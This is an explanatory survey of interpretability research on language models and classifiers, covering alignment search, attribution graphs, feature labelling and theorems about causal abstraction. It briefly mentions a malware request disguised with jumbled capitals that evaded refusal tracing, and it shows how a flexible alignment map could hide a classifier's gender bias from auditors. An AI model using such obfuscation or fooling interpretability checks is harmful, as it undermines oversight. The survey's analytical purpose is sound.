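Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had not been trained specifically for the task. Alpaca had to say yes only if a given price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four graphs, each of which would solve the task perfectly, and extended the search to also learn how many coordinates each concept needs.

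| Intermediate concept in the graph | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two graphs did as well as expected, given Alpaca's own errors. The other two did clearly worse, but still scored 40–50% of the way from a random rotation to Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The boundary checks appeared around layer 10, shortly after the price, and again at the end of the prompt. Each needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

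The alignments also carried over to new prompts, which is more convincing evidence. A rotation learned with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94, and the same rotation scored 0.95 with the limits $2.51 and $5.51. The score was still 0.83 with irrelevant text in front of the prompt, or with "True" and "False" as the requested answers instead of "yes" and "no". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the graph with both limits scored 0.71, so Alpaca probably used much the same process when it failed.

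Wu and colleagues also ran the search on an untrained network with random weights. The resulting alignments scored up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The search could even find a subspace that made the network output "dog" or "give". All of these alignments dropped to zero in the transfer tests. A hospital should therefore ask for scores on kinds of posts that were not used in the search, such as posts from another clinic.

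With those checks, a high score is good evidence that a state carries the concept's influence on the answer, for this task and for inputs like the ones tested. It doesn't show that the graph is complete. The graph with only the lower limit scored 0.90 because it leaves the upper-limit check, which Alpaca also has to make, inside the equation for the answer. Wu and colleagues write that even a score of 100% would identify a correct structure but perhaps not the only one. A low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent. The network may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate, or nobody may have proposed the right graph.

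### Graphs that are right for some inputs

Many scores fall between chance and perfect. One explanation is that the network processes different inputs in different ways, so each of several graphs correctly describes it on some inputs.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers. They compared graphs that store one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. An example from Stanford AI Lab shows how the graphs' predictions differ. Suppose the base input is 1 + 3 + 5 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6. If we copy the sum of the first two numbers from the source into the base, the answer should be 9 + 5 = 14. If we copy the total, it should be 15.

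Up to layer 4, GPT-2 kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In between, no informative graph fitted completely. Of the graphs that store the sum of two numbers, the one for the first two fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. The graph that stores only the total scored perfectly in every layer, but this is trivial because swapping everything that matters for the answer is bound to produce the source's answer.

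Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several graphs into one that uses different intermediate concepts for different inputs, and none for some. They measure a combined graph's strength by the number of inputs for which it uses intermediate concepts. There is a trade-off between strength and accuracy, because a graph without intermediate concepts can't be wrong about the inside of the network. On the addition task and a logic task, combined graphs explained more inputs than single ones at every level of accuracy.

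For the headache classifier, a combined graph might apply the two-concept rule to posts that list symptoms and leave rambling ones unexplained. The hospital would then know which patients the explanation covers. But if we assign each post to whichever graph fits it, some of the fit will be luck, so we also need a rule for assigning posts that works on new ones.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such rules and use them to improve the graph. They trained GPT-2 small on a puzzle with six symbols, t₀ to t₅. Three conditions determine the answer:

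- o₁: t₂ and t₄ differ
- o₂: t₀ and t₅ differ
- o₃: t₁ and t₃ are the same

The answer is true if (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃. GPT-2 learned to predict the answer with 99.7% accuracy. Since it was trained only on the answers, it could equally have learned to compute (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃), which always gives the same result.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a graph that was too simple, in which the only variable was the answer itself. Distributed alignment search found a nearly perfect alignment at the final position, as one would expect. It also found one at an earlier position in layer 7, with an accuracy of about 0.78. To find out what this second state represented, they did the following:

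1. Take inputs that the network answers correctly, and swap the state between every two of them in both directions.
2. Connect two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer.
3. Search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. The best bucket is too hard to find exactly, so the search starts from the ten inputs with the most connections and adds one input at a time.
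4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In the main bucket, o₁ AND o₂ was false, so the answer depends only on o₃. Swaps within that bucket therefore can't distinguish a state that holds only o₃ from one that holds the whole answer. Swaps between buckets failed. For example, suppose o₁ and o₂ are true in the base and o₃ is false, while all three are false in the source. The simple graph predicts that the swap will change the answer to false. But if the state holds only o₃, the swap leaves o₁ AND o₂ true in the base, and the answer stays true.

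We can check this explanation by calculating the score it predicts. Suppose the conditions are independent and each is true half the time. If o₃ is true in the source, the network and the graph both give "true". If o₃ is false, they agree only when o₁ AND o₂ has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 10 cases out of 16. A state that holds only o₃ should therefore score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured.

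They then added o₄ = o₁ AND o₂ to the graph and repeated the procedure. The search found o₄ almost perfectly at a later position in layer 7, and a weaker signal for it in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs by that weaker signal, o₁ was always false in one bucket, which suggested splitting o₄ into o₁ and o₂. After two rounds they had the full graph, and they concluded that GPT-2 computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ rather than the equivalent formula.

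The second round is weaker evidence than the first. If o₁ is false in both inputs, so is o₄, and the graph predicts that swapping o₄ changes nothing. A state with no effect would therefore pass every test in that bucket. A separate alignment search, which found o₁ itself at the same place in layer 5, gives better support. Li and colleagues also knew the three conditions beforehand, so they could easily see what the inputs in a bucket had in common, whereas with patients' posts someone would have to work that out.

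### Buckets in two pretrained models

The next experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues did not train. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The proposed graph has one concept, the position of the relevant statement in the list. If we copy this position from a prompt that asks about the last statement into one that asks about the first, the model should name the person in the last statement.

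Only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions. The good bucket was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last. Assigning new prompts to the bucket by these positions gave a swap accuracy of 90%. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, raised this to 98%. These swaps are informative because the statements within the bucket differ, so most swaps should change the answer. For statements in the middle of the list, the model must rely at least partly on something other than this position state.

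In the last experiment, Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which language people speak in a given city. They trained a subspace to change the language without changing the city's country, continent or time zone. On new pairs, its accuracy was only 14.3%. The bucketing procedure found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace represents a few coarse language groups.

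Even that conclusion is hard to draw from these scores, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English" and would succeed even if the subspace held no information. To rule out that such swaps explain the overall score, we would need to know how often two cities in the sample share a language. If the share is near 14%, a subspace with no information would get the same overall score. The 2021 study of BERT avoided this problem by requiring each group to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, and the bucketing procedure would benefit from a stricter version of this rule.

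### What the training signal leaves out

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that distributed alignment search shares a weakness with interchange intervention accuracy. Its training objective also uses only the high-level model's answer after the swap, not that model's variables, equations or arrows.

Muratore and Mathis use this to simplify the method. Suppose a multiple-choice question, the base, has the options X, C, P and A, and the second option, C, is correct. We swap in the state for "position of the correct option" from another question, the source, whose fourth option is correct, so the model should answer A. Researchers usually get this prediction by writing an algorithm that solves the question. Muratore and Mathis specify only the possible answers and the rule that the base takes over the source's position. They read the source's position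 from the model's probabilities, so they don't need to know the correct answers.

With the same amount of data and training, their method did about as well as distributed alignment search. It was better at reproducing the model's mistakes. On school science questions where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the swap carried the wrong choice over to the base question in 85.9% of cases with their method, and in 72.1% when they trained the subspace on correct answers. For explaining a classifier's misdiagnoses, it is therefore better to train on the classifier's own answers than on a doctor's.

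Two graphs therefore receive the same score if they predict the same answers for all the swaps performed. In the earlier CV classifier P, gender affects the rating directly, while in Q it affects the perceived quality of the degree. Replacing the gender state from a woman's CV with one from a man's raises her rating by half a point in both, so this swap can't distinguish the two graphs. Swapping the state for the degree can, as the earlier comparison showed. We could also swap the gender state and check whether the state for the degree changes, but this requires a trustworthy alignment for both concepts.

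Even when swaps within a subspace succeed, the concept may also affect the answer through something outside it. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace on questions with lettered options and applied it to questions with numbered ones. The model answered 95% of the numbered questions correctly, but when they swapped in a new position, its answer changed to match less than half the time. Its answers to those questions must depend partly on something outside the subspace.

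### How many swaps are enough

All these scores are averages over a sample of swaps, and most studies report them without error margins. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate of

θ = E_{(X,I)∼D×Π}[Y(X, I)],

where D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. If we fix the number of tests n in advance and draw them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average is within

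√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. For 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 swaps and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445. Pairing 100 posts in every possible way gives almost 10,000 swaps, but they don't count as 10,000 independent tests, because each post appears in many of them.

In practice, researchers look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which makes this margin too narrow. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, whose margins hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. The simplest version has a margin of 4.6 points after 5,000 tests, compared with 1.9 for a fixed sample. A version that gives narrower margins when the results vary little needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. In one case, it took 64 tests instead of 1,141 to establish a score of at least 0.90.

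Researchers can also use the method to focus on suspected failures. If they test posts with a fever four times as often as Π prescribes, they give each of those results a quarter of the weight, so the average still describes the original distribution. They must also correct for choosing the best of many places to swap. A hospital that tries 100 combinations of layer and position needs about 1,660 swaps for each, instead of 738, to get a margin of 5 points that holds for all of them.

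Asiaee tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on components of GPT-2, not on concept graphs of language models. In the digit experiments, how often a simplified network matched the original depended strongly on Π. One simplified network matched in 99% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

The guarantee covers only how precisely we have measured the score, and Asiaee says that it doesn't establish whether the graph captures the right causal structure. The two-concept graph is the wrong graph for network B, but with enough swaps we could still certify its 75% score to any precision.

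## Evidence from graphs built out of internal features

Interchange interventions test graphs that somebody has already proposed. If the hospital's classifier relies on something nobody thought of, such as how dramatically patients write, the tests for light sensitivity and fever may give middling scores without showing why. Another approach starts with the network's activations. Researchers break them into many small pieces called features, work out what each feature stands for, and then draw arrows between the features.

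### Finding the features

The network's own units often make poor pieces because, as mentioned earlier, one unit usually helps represent several concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations h into a list of feature strengths c, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds h from c:

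c = TopK(W_enc(h − b₁) + b₂)

h ≈ W_dec c + b₁

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b so that the rebuilt activations come close to the real ones. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Other versions use a penalty instead of a fixed k. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so with 13 active features, the autoencoder describes h as a sum of 13 directions, each multiplied by its strength. Nothing in this training refers to human concepts, so a feature may or may not correspond to one.

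### Arrows within a single layer

The simplest way to get from features to a graph is to learn the arrows from data, as Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, did in March 2026. They ran GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer version of GPT-2, on 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests. They recorded the activations at layer 12 and averaged them over all the words of a question. Their sparse autoencoder had 256 features, of which 13 were active for each question. For each test, they took the 64 features that were active most often and looked for the graph W that minimises

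‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W).

Each row of C holds the feature strengths for one question, and W_ij is the strength of the arrow from feature i to feature j. The first term is small if a weighted sum of each feature's parents predicts that feature well. The second term removes weak arrows. The third, h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64, adds up the strengths of all closed loops, so it is zero only if the graph has no cycles. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

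These arrows describe statistical dependence, not influence within a run of GPT-2. All 64 features come from the same layer, and the network computes a layer's activations from earlier layers, not from each other. A feature at an early word can affect later words only through later layers. The dependence may come from the wording of the questions or from shared causes in earlier layers. Some of it may also come from the autoencoder, which allows exactly 13 features to be active at once, so one feature becoming active pushes another out.

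As with graphs learned from concept labels, several graphs are consistent with such data, and the method's choice of arrow direction depends on the scale of the feature strengths. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 4 and 1. An arrow into the first feature reduces the average squared error by 0.8² × 4 = 2.56, while an arrow into the second reduces it by only 0.64. Ignoring the small penalties, the method will therefore point the arrow at the feature with the larger variance. Multiplying the second feature's strengths by ten and dividing its direction vector by ten reverses the arrow without changing the rebuilt activations.

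Meherab and colleagues introduced a causal fidelity score to evaluate their graphs. They set one feature to zero and measure how much the predictions CW change for the features its arrows point to. They do this for 20 features chosen by a given method, each paired with a feature chosen at random. The score is the average ratio of the chosen feature's effect to the random feature's effect, with each ratio capped at 10.

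| Method | Features it chooses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal concept graph | Those with the most outgoing arrows | 5.65 |
| "Tracing" | Those whose strength varies most | 3.38 |
| Feature ranking | Those with the greatest strength | 2.48 |
| Random choice | Any | 1.03 |

The calculation uses only the fitted equations and does not run GPT-2 again. Setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by exactly the strength of i times W_ij, so a feature's effect score is its total strength times the average strength of its outgoing arrows. Redirecting every arrow to a different feature while keeping its strength would not change this score. The score measures how important the nodes are in the graph, but not whether the arrows are correct.

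Even as a measure of importance, the score is biased in the graph's favour. A random feature often has no outgoing arrows, so its effect is zero and the ratio reaches the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the true score is higher than reported. But if half of the random features had no arrows and all the other ratios were 1, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is close to their result.

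There are other reasons for caution. The "tracing" method is a simplified imitation of another method and omits its interventions. Random choice scored 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three tests, which is odd because the score should depend on the graph, and each test used a different one. The highest score was for LogiQA, where the recorded prompts had almost no words because the dataset stores its text in separate fields. GPT-2 may have received these nearly empty prompts. The features are also identified only by numbers, such as C18 and C40, so a doctor couldn't use the graph even if it were right.

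### Tracing one answer through the layers

Arrows between features in different layers can stand for real influence. The best-known graphs of this kind are the attribution graphs of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method has five steps:

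1. Train a replacement for the network's MLPs, the components that rework each word's activations on their own. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version used here, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.
2. Adapt the replacement to a single prompt. Add error terms that make up the difference between the predicted and the real MLP outputs, and fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word takes from each earlier word, at their original values.
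3. Calculate the arrows. The arrow from feature s to feature t is A = a_s × w, where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight connecting the two.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group related features by hand into "supernodes" and name them.

With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the values on its incoming arrows. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input.

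The adapted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original network, but this is not evidence for the graph, because the error terms are designed to make up any difference between the two. In a fairer test without error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original gave its top token a probability of at least 80%.

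In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a second path, from "capital" to "say a capital", joins it. There is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step reasoning exists alongside something more like a memorised association. Showing only Dallas, Texas and Austin in a row would leave out part of how Haiku gets its answer.

The same method produced a graph much like the one the hospital wants. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a mild headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. When asked which other symptom to check, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph runs from her symptoms to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and from there to further signs of that condition. Pregnancy has the strongest arrow to preeclampsia,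 followed by blood pressure. A weaker path leads to gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

### Checking the arrows in the original network

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers must test it on the original. They usually suppress a group of features, often by setting them to the negative of their normal strength, and compare the results with the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. These results support both the graph's arrows and its separation of the two paths. In the medical case, suppressing preeclampsia made Haiku ask about decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile duct disorders on the weaker path.

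Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. However, some of the agreement is automatic. Their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph's direct arrows. They therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also changed whole groups of features at a time, so their tests could not check the graphs' much finer predictions.

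Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original network. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a good but imperfect guide to which influences are strong. They also made the same small changes to the replacement network and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect). The differences grew considerably over more layers, so a single short arrow is more trustworthy than a long chain.

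The number of steps in a chain also depends partly on the tool. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. Merging them makes the graph easier to read but hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original network contains that chain, the simpler graph is unfaithful to the network.

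### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes that still cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms are one reason for failure, because they feed into other nodes but the graph does not explain where they come from. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. When someone disguised a request for malware with jumbled capital letters and spelling, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms, and the refusal could not be traced to its source. In causal abstraction terms, the error terms are a leftover cell that does affect the answer.

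Because these graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can also leave out how the model chose its answer. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for words that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on the attention patterns. The same problem could arise with a classifier that answers with the letter of a diagnosis.

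Attribution graphs also show only active features. Under the earlier rule, a patient has a migraine if there is light sensitivity and no fever. When a patient has no fever, any fever features are inactive, so the graph shows a path from light sensitivity to migraine but doesn't show that a fever would have blocked it. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts. They used this method to explain why Haiku declines to name a sport for the unknown "Michael Batkin" but names one for Michael Jordan. Its "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them.

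The hospital would need many such graphs to learn what the classifier does in general. In August 2025, researchers from five organisations published a joint review of the method, in which Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Several groups had by then rebuilt the method for small open models. Their graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings, although error terms often blocked the important paths. The replications also raised a doubt about the features. Other work gives evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition instead show features that each recognise certain pairs of numbers, such as one ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Hanna and colleagues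 suspect that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures. If so, a transcoder can give the right outputs on each prompt and still misrepresent how the network organises its concepts.

OpenMOSS has since extended the method to attention. According to Neuronpedia, a website for viewing features and graphs, the new version adds interpretable attention nodes and shows which pairs of features draw attention from one word to another. It is available for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and includes a new graph of the Dallas example.

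Meanwhile, the largest teams have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team used to aim mainly to explain networks fully in terms of interpretable components, but now focuses more on immediate safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

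### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having a person or a language model describe what the texts have in common. If the top texts all come from people whose headaches get worse in bright rooms, "light sensitivity" would be a natural label, but "complaints about lighting" or "migraine" might fit just as well. The label is a hypothesis about when the feature is active and, in a causal graph, also about what the feature does.

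*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys how researchers test such labels. The most common test gives a language model the label and a new text, and asks it to predict how active the feature will be at each word. In an early study that labelled individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels produced predictions that reached a correlation of 0.8 with the real activity. The scores may also partly reflect the predicting model, which could predict poorly from an accurate label or guess well despite an inaccurate one.

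Other tests change the feature and check whether the output changes as the label implies. A label can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, as "fever" would for the unused fever unit in network B. Feldhus and Kopf find a growing demand for causal tests. According to a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

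Ameisen and colleagues tested their feature labels for addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recording exactly when each feature was active. They found that some of their first labels, which were based on example texts, were wrong. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it represented the intermediate step of adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which produces a sum ending in 5. A feature for light sensitivity can't be checked this thoroughly, because nobody can run the model on every possible post.

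Features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. A general feature can fail to activate on cases that have their own more specific features, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A "light sensitivity" feature might not activate on posts that use the medical term "photophobia". Suppressing it would then not change the predictions for those posts, even if the classifier relies on light sensitivity in them.

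Grouping features into supernodes helps with this, but researchers must also judge which features belong together. The "preeclampsia" group, for example, combined features for the word, its symptoms and general discussion of the condition. Labelling and grouping the features of a single graph can take a researcher one or two hours, so several teams have tried to automate the process.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, argue that the texts that activate a unit most strongly aren't enough to reveal its role. They work with the network's own neurons, which recent work found to give graphs about as compact as those from sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore describes each neuron by which words of the prompt drive it and which possible answers it promotes. If a is the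 similarity of two neurons' inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

2ab / (a + b).

Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions have b = 0, so their similarity is zero. Such opposites make up 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group under simpler clustering methods, but 0.1% or less under ADAG. Suppressing a group of opposites could have little effect on the answer even if each neuron has a large effect on its own.

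On questions about state capitals, ADAG's descriptions predicted what drives a group about as well as people's labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The descriptions predicted the group's effect on the answer better than the labels did, with 0.81 against 0.65. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

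Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes, and asked it to group the features. This cost between 3 and 61 cents per graph. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing these groups in Gemma-2-2B made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

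The labelling model was also given the prompt and the most likely answers, and its training data surely included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its labels may therefore reflect that fact rather than what the groups represent. The interventions show that the groups affect the output, but swapping one state for another, as Lindsey and colleagues did, would be a stricter test of whether the labels are right. On arithmetic, where the structure is less obvious from the prompt, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. A labelling model with good medical knowledge might similarly produce labels that form a sensible path from symptoms to diagnosis, even if the classifier reaches its answer differently.

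### What the activations should contain in theory

It would be easier to judge labels if we knew how a network represents concepts in the first place. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose an answer for the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. They assume that hidden concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ, each with a few possible values, give rise to both the text x and the next token. They prove that under certain conditions, the list f(x) is approximately

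f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b.

Here p(z₁ | x) is the probability of each value of the first concept given the text, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant. The network thus stores a linear mixture of the logarithms of these probabilities. On this account, a concept graph whose node for light sensitivity is either "present" or "absent" reduces a probability to one of two values.

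The proof needs three conditions. First, the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens must be varied enough. Second, the text must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. This is a reasonable assumption for a concept like "the post mentions a fever", but not for "the patient has a fever" if the post doesn't say. Third, the distribution of concepts must be nearly the same whichever token comes next, and the permitted difference shrinks as the text leaves less doubt.

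The third condition is hard to accept for a classifier. Suppose light sensitivity is present in 90% of the posts followed by "migraine" and 20% of those followed by "influenza". The two distributions of concepts then differ by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem requires this difference to be small compared with 1/|log(1 − e^(−H))|, where H is the remaining doubt, measured as entropy. This bound is 0.22 when H = 0.01. Liu, Gao and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that most tokens relate to only a few concepts, but one concept strongly tied to the answer is enough to violate it.

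Even where the theorem holds, nobody knows the matrix A, and many different sets of beliefs could produce the same activations. The ambiguity is clearest when there are more concepts than numbers in the list, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 3 doesn't tell us what they are. Liu, Gao and colleagues narrow down the possibilities by assuming that each text involves only a few concepts. They apply this assumption to the probabilities, rather than pushing the recovered values towards zero as sparse autoencoders do. The recovered values are logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a value of zero means certainty that the concept is present. They report advantages over sparse autoencoders in tests on three families of language models and 113 datasets.

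The theorem covers only the final list of numbers, while most features in an attribution graph come from earlier layers. It also allows concepts to depend on each other in any way. Perfectly unmixing the numbers would therefore let the hospital see how strongly the classifier represents fever or light sensitivity by the end of a post, but not whether one representation had influenced the other during the computation.

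## Theorems and control tests: fitting any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions need an alignment map, and most of the maps in the experiments so far have been rotations. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, including highly nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. If any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

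A concept graph with its equations is an algorithm in this sense. If we take the classifier's own diagnoses as the task, any concept graph that gives the same diagnoses can pass every interchange intervention, even if the classifier works differently.

### The five assumptions

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, because each one is a finite string of tokens.
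2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has this property if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer. Some language models can't produce certain rare tokens, but a classifier only needs the names of three diseases.
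4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Network B from the earlier example violates the second assumption, because two kinds of patient produce the same activations. But large networks rarely erase information so completely, and the theorem applies even if only a faint trace remains.

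### A map that does the network's work

To see how the proof works, suppose B has such a trace, and that its second unit is 1 for a patient with only a fever and 1.001 for a patient with both symptoms. The output doesn't depend on this difference and is "migraine" whenever the first unit is above 0.5. We then translate the two units into two new coordinates.

| Patient | First unit | Second unit | New coordinates |
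|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| Light sensitivity only | 1 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Both symptoms | 0 | 1.001 | 4, 4 |

Each new coordinate alone identifies the patient. We use the first to represent light sensitivity, with 3 and 4 meaning "present", and leave the second unassigned.

We swap light sensitivity from the patient with both symptoms into the patient with neither, which gives 4, 1. The two-concept graph predicts migraine, because the base patient gains light sensitivity and has no fever. B originally failed this test. But no patient produces 4, 1, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose 0.9 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and B outputs "migraine". If we do the same for the other eleven mixed combinations, B passes all 16 swaps. However, we applied the rule "light sensitivity and not fever" ourselves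 when we filled in the translation, and B only copied its first unit, as before.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer. A list of inputs produces a list of activation patterns. There are far more real numbers than items on any list, so every pattern can have a code in which each coordinate identifies the whole pattern. For the same reason, there is always an unused activation pattern that leads to the desired answer, so each swapped combination can have its own. The fifth assumption is necessary because the map has no influence when nothing is swapped. Translating activations into the new coordinates and back leaves them unchanged.

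The same construction can hide a classifier's gender bias from an employer. The earlier CV classifier Q rates a man's degree above a woman's, and swapping the state that represents the degree was supposed to reveal this. But Q's number for the quality of the degree takes a different value (0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5) for each of the four kinds of CV, so it identifies the kind of CV. Given a spare unit, an unrestricted map could make Q pass every test of P's graph, in which gender has no effect on how the classifier rates the degree.

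### Fitting trained and untrained networks

The proof only shows that such maps exist. To test whether they can be learned through training, Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. Their network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. They compared three kinds of alignment map: an identity map, which assigns single units to concepts; a linear map, which is in effect a rotation; and a non-linear map, which is a small neural network that can be run backwards. They measured accuracy on swaps not used to train the maps.

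The identity map generally did worst. With a linear map, the graph that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With the non-linear map, this graph fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer suggested that the network makes these comparisons early and then merges them.

Another graph, which stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, chance level, with all three maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the non-linear map was too small to learn the necessary translation. When trained on only 1,000 swaps instead of 1,280,000, it could fit more than 99% of them, presumably by memorising them. The information about the first object was also very weak. In the third layer, the closest two inputs with the same results for both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest two with different results were 0.015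 apart.

The graph with two comparisons scored over 80% with the most flexible map, even on networks with random weights. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar scores.

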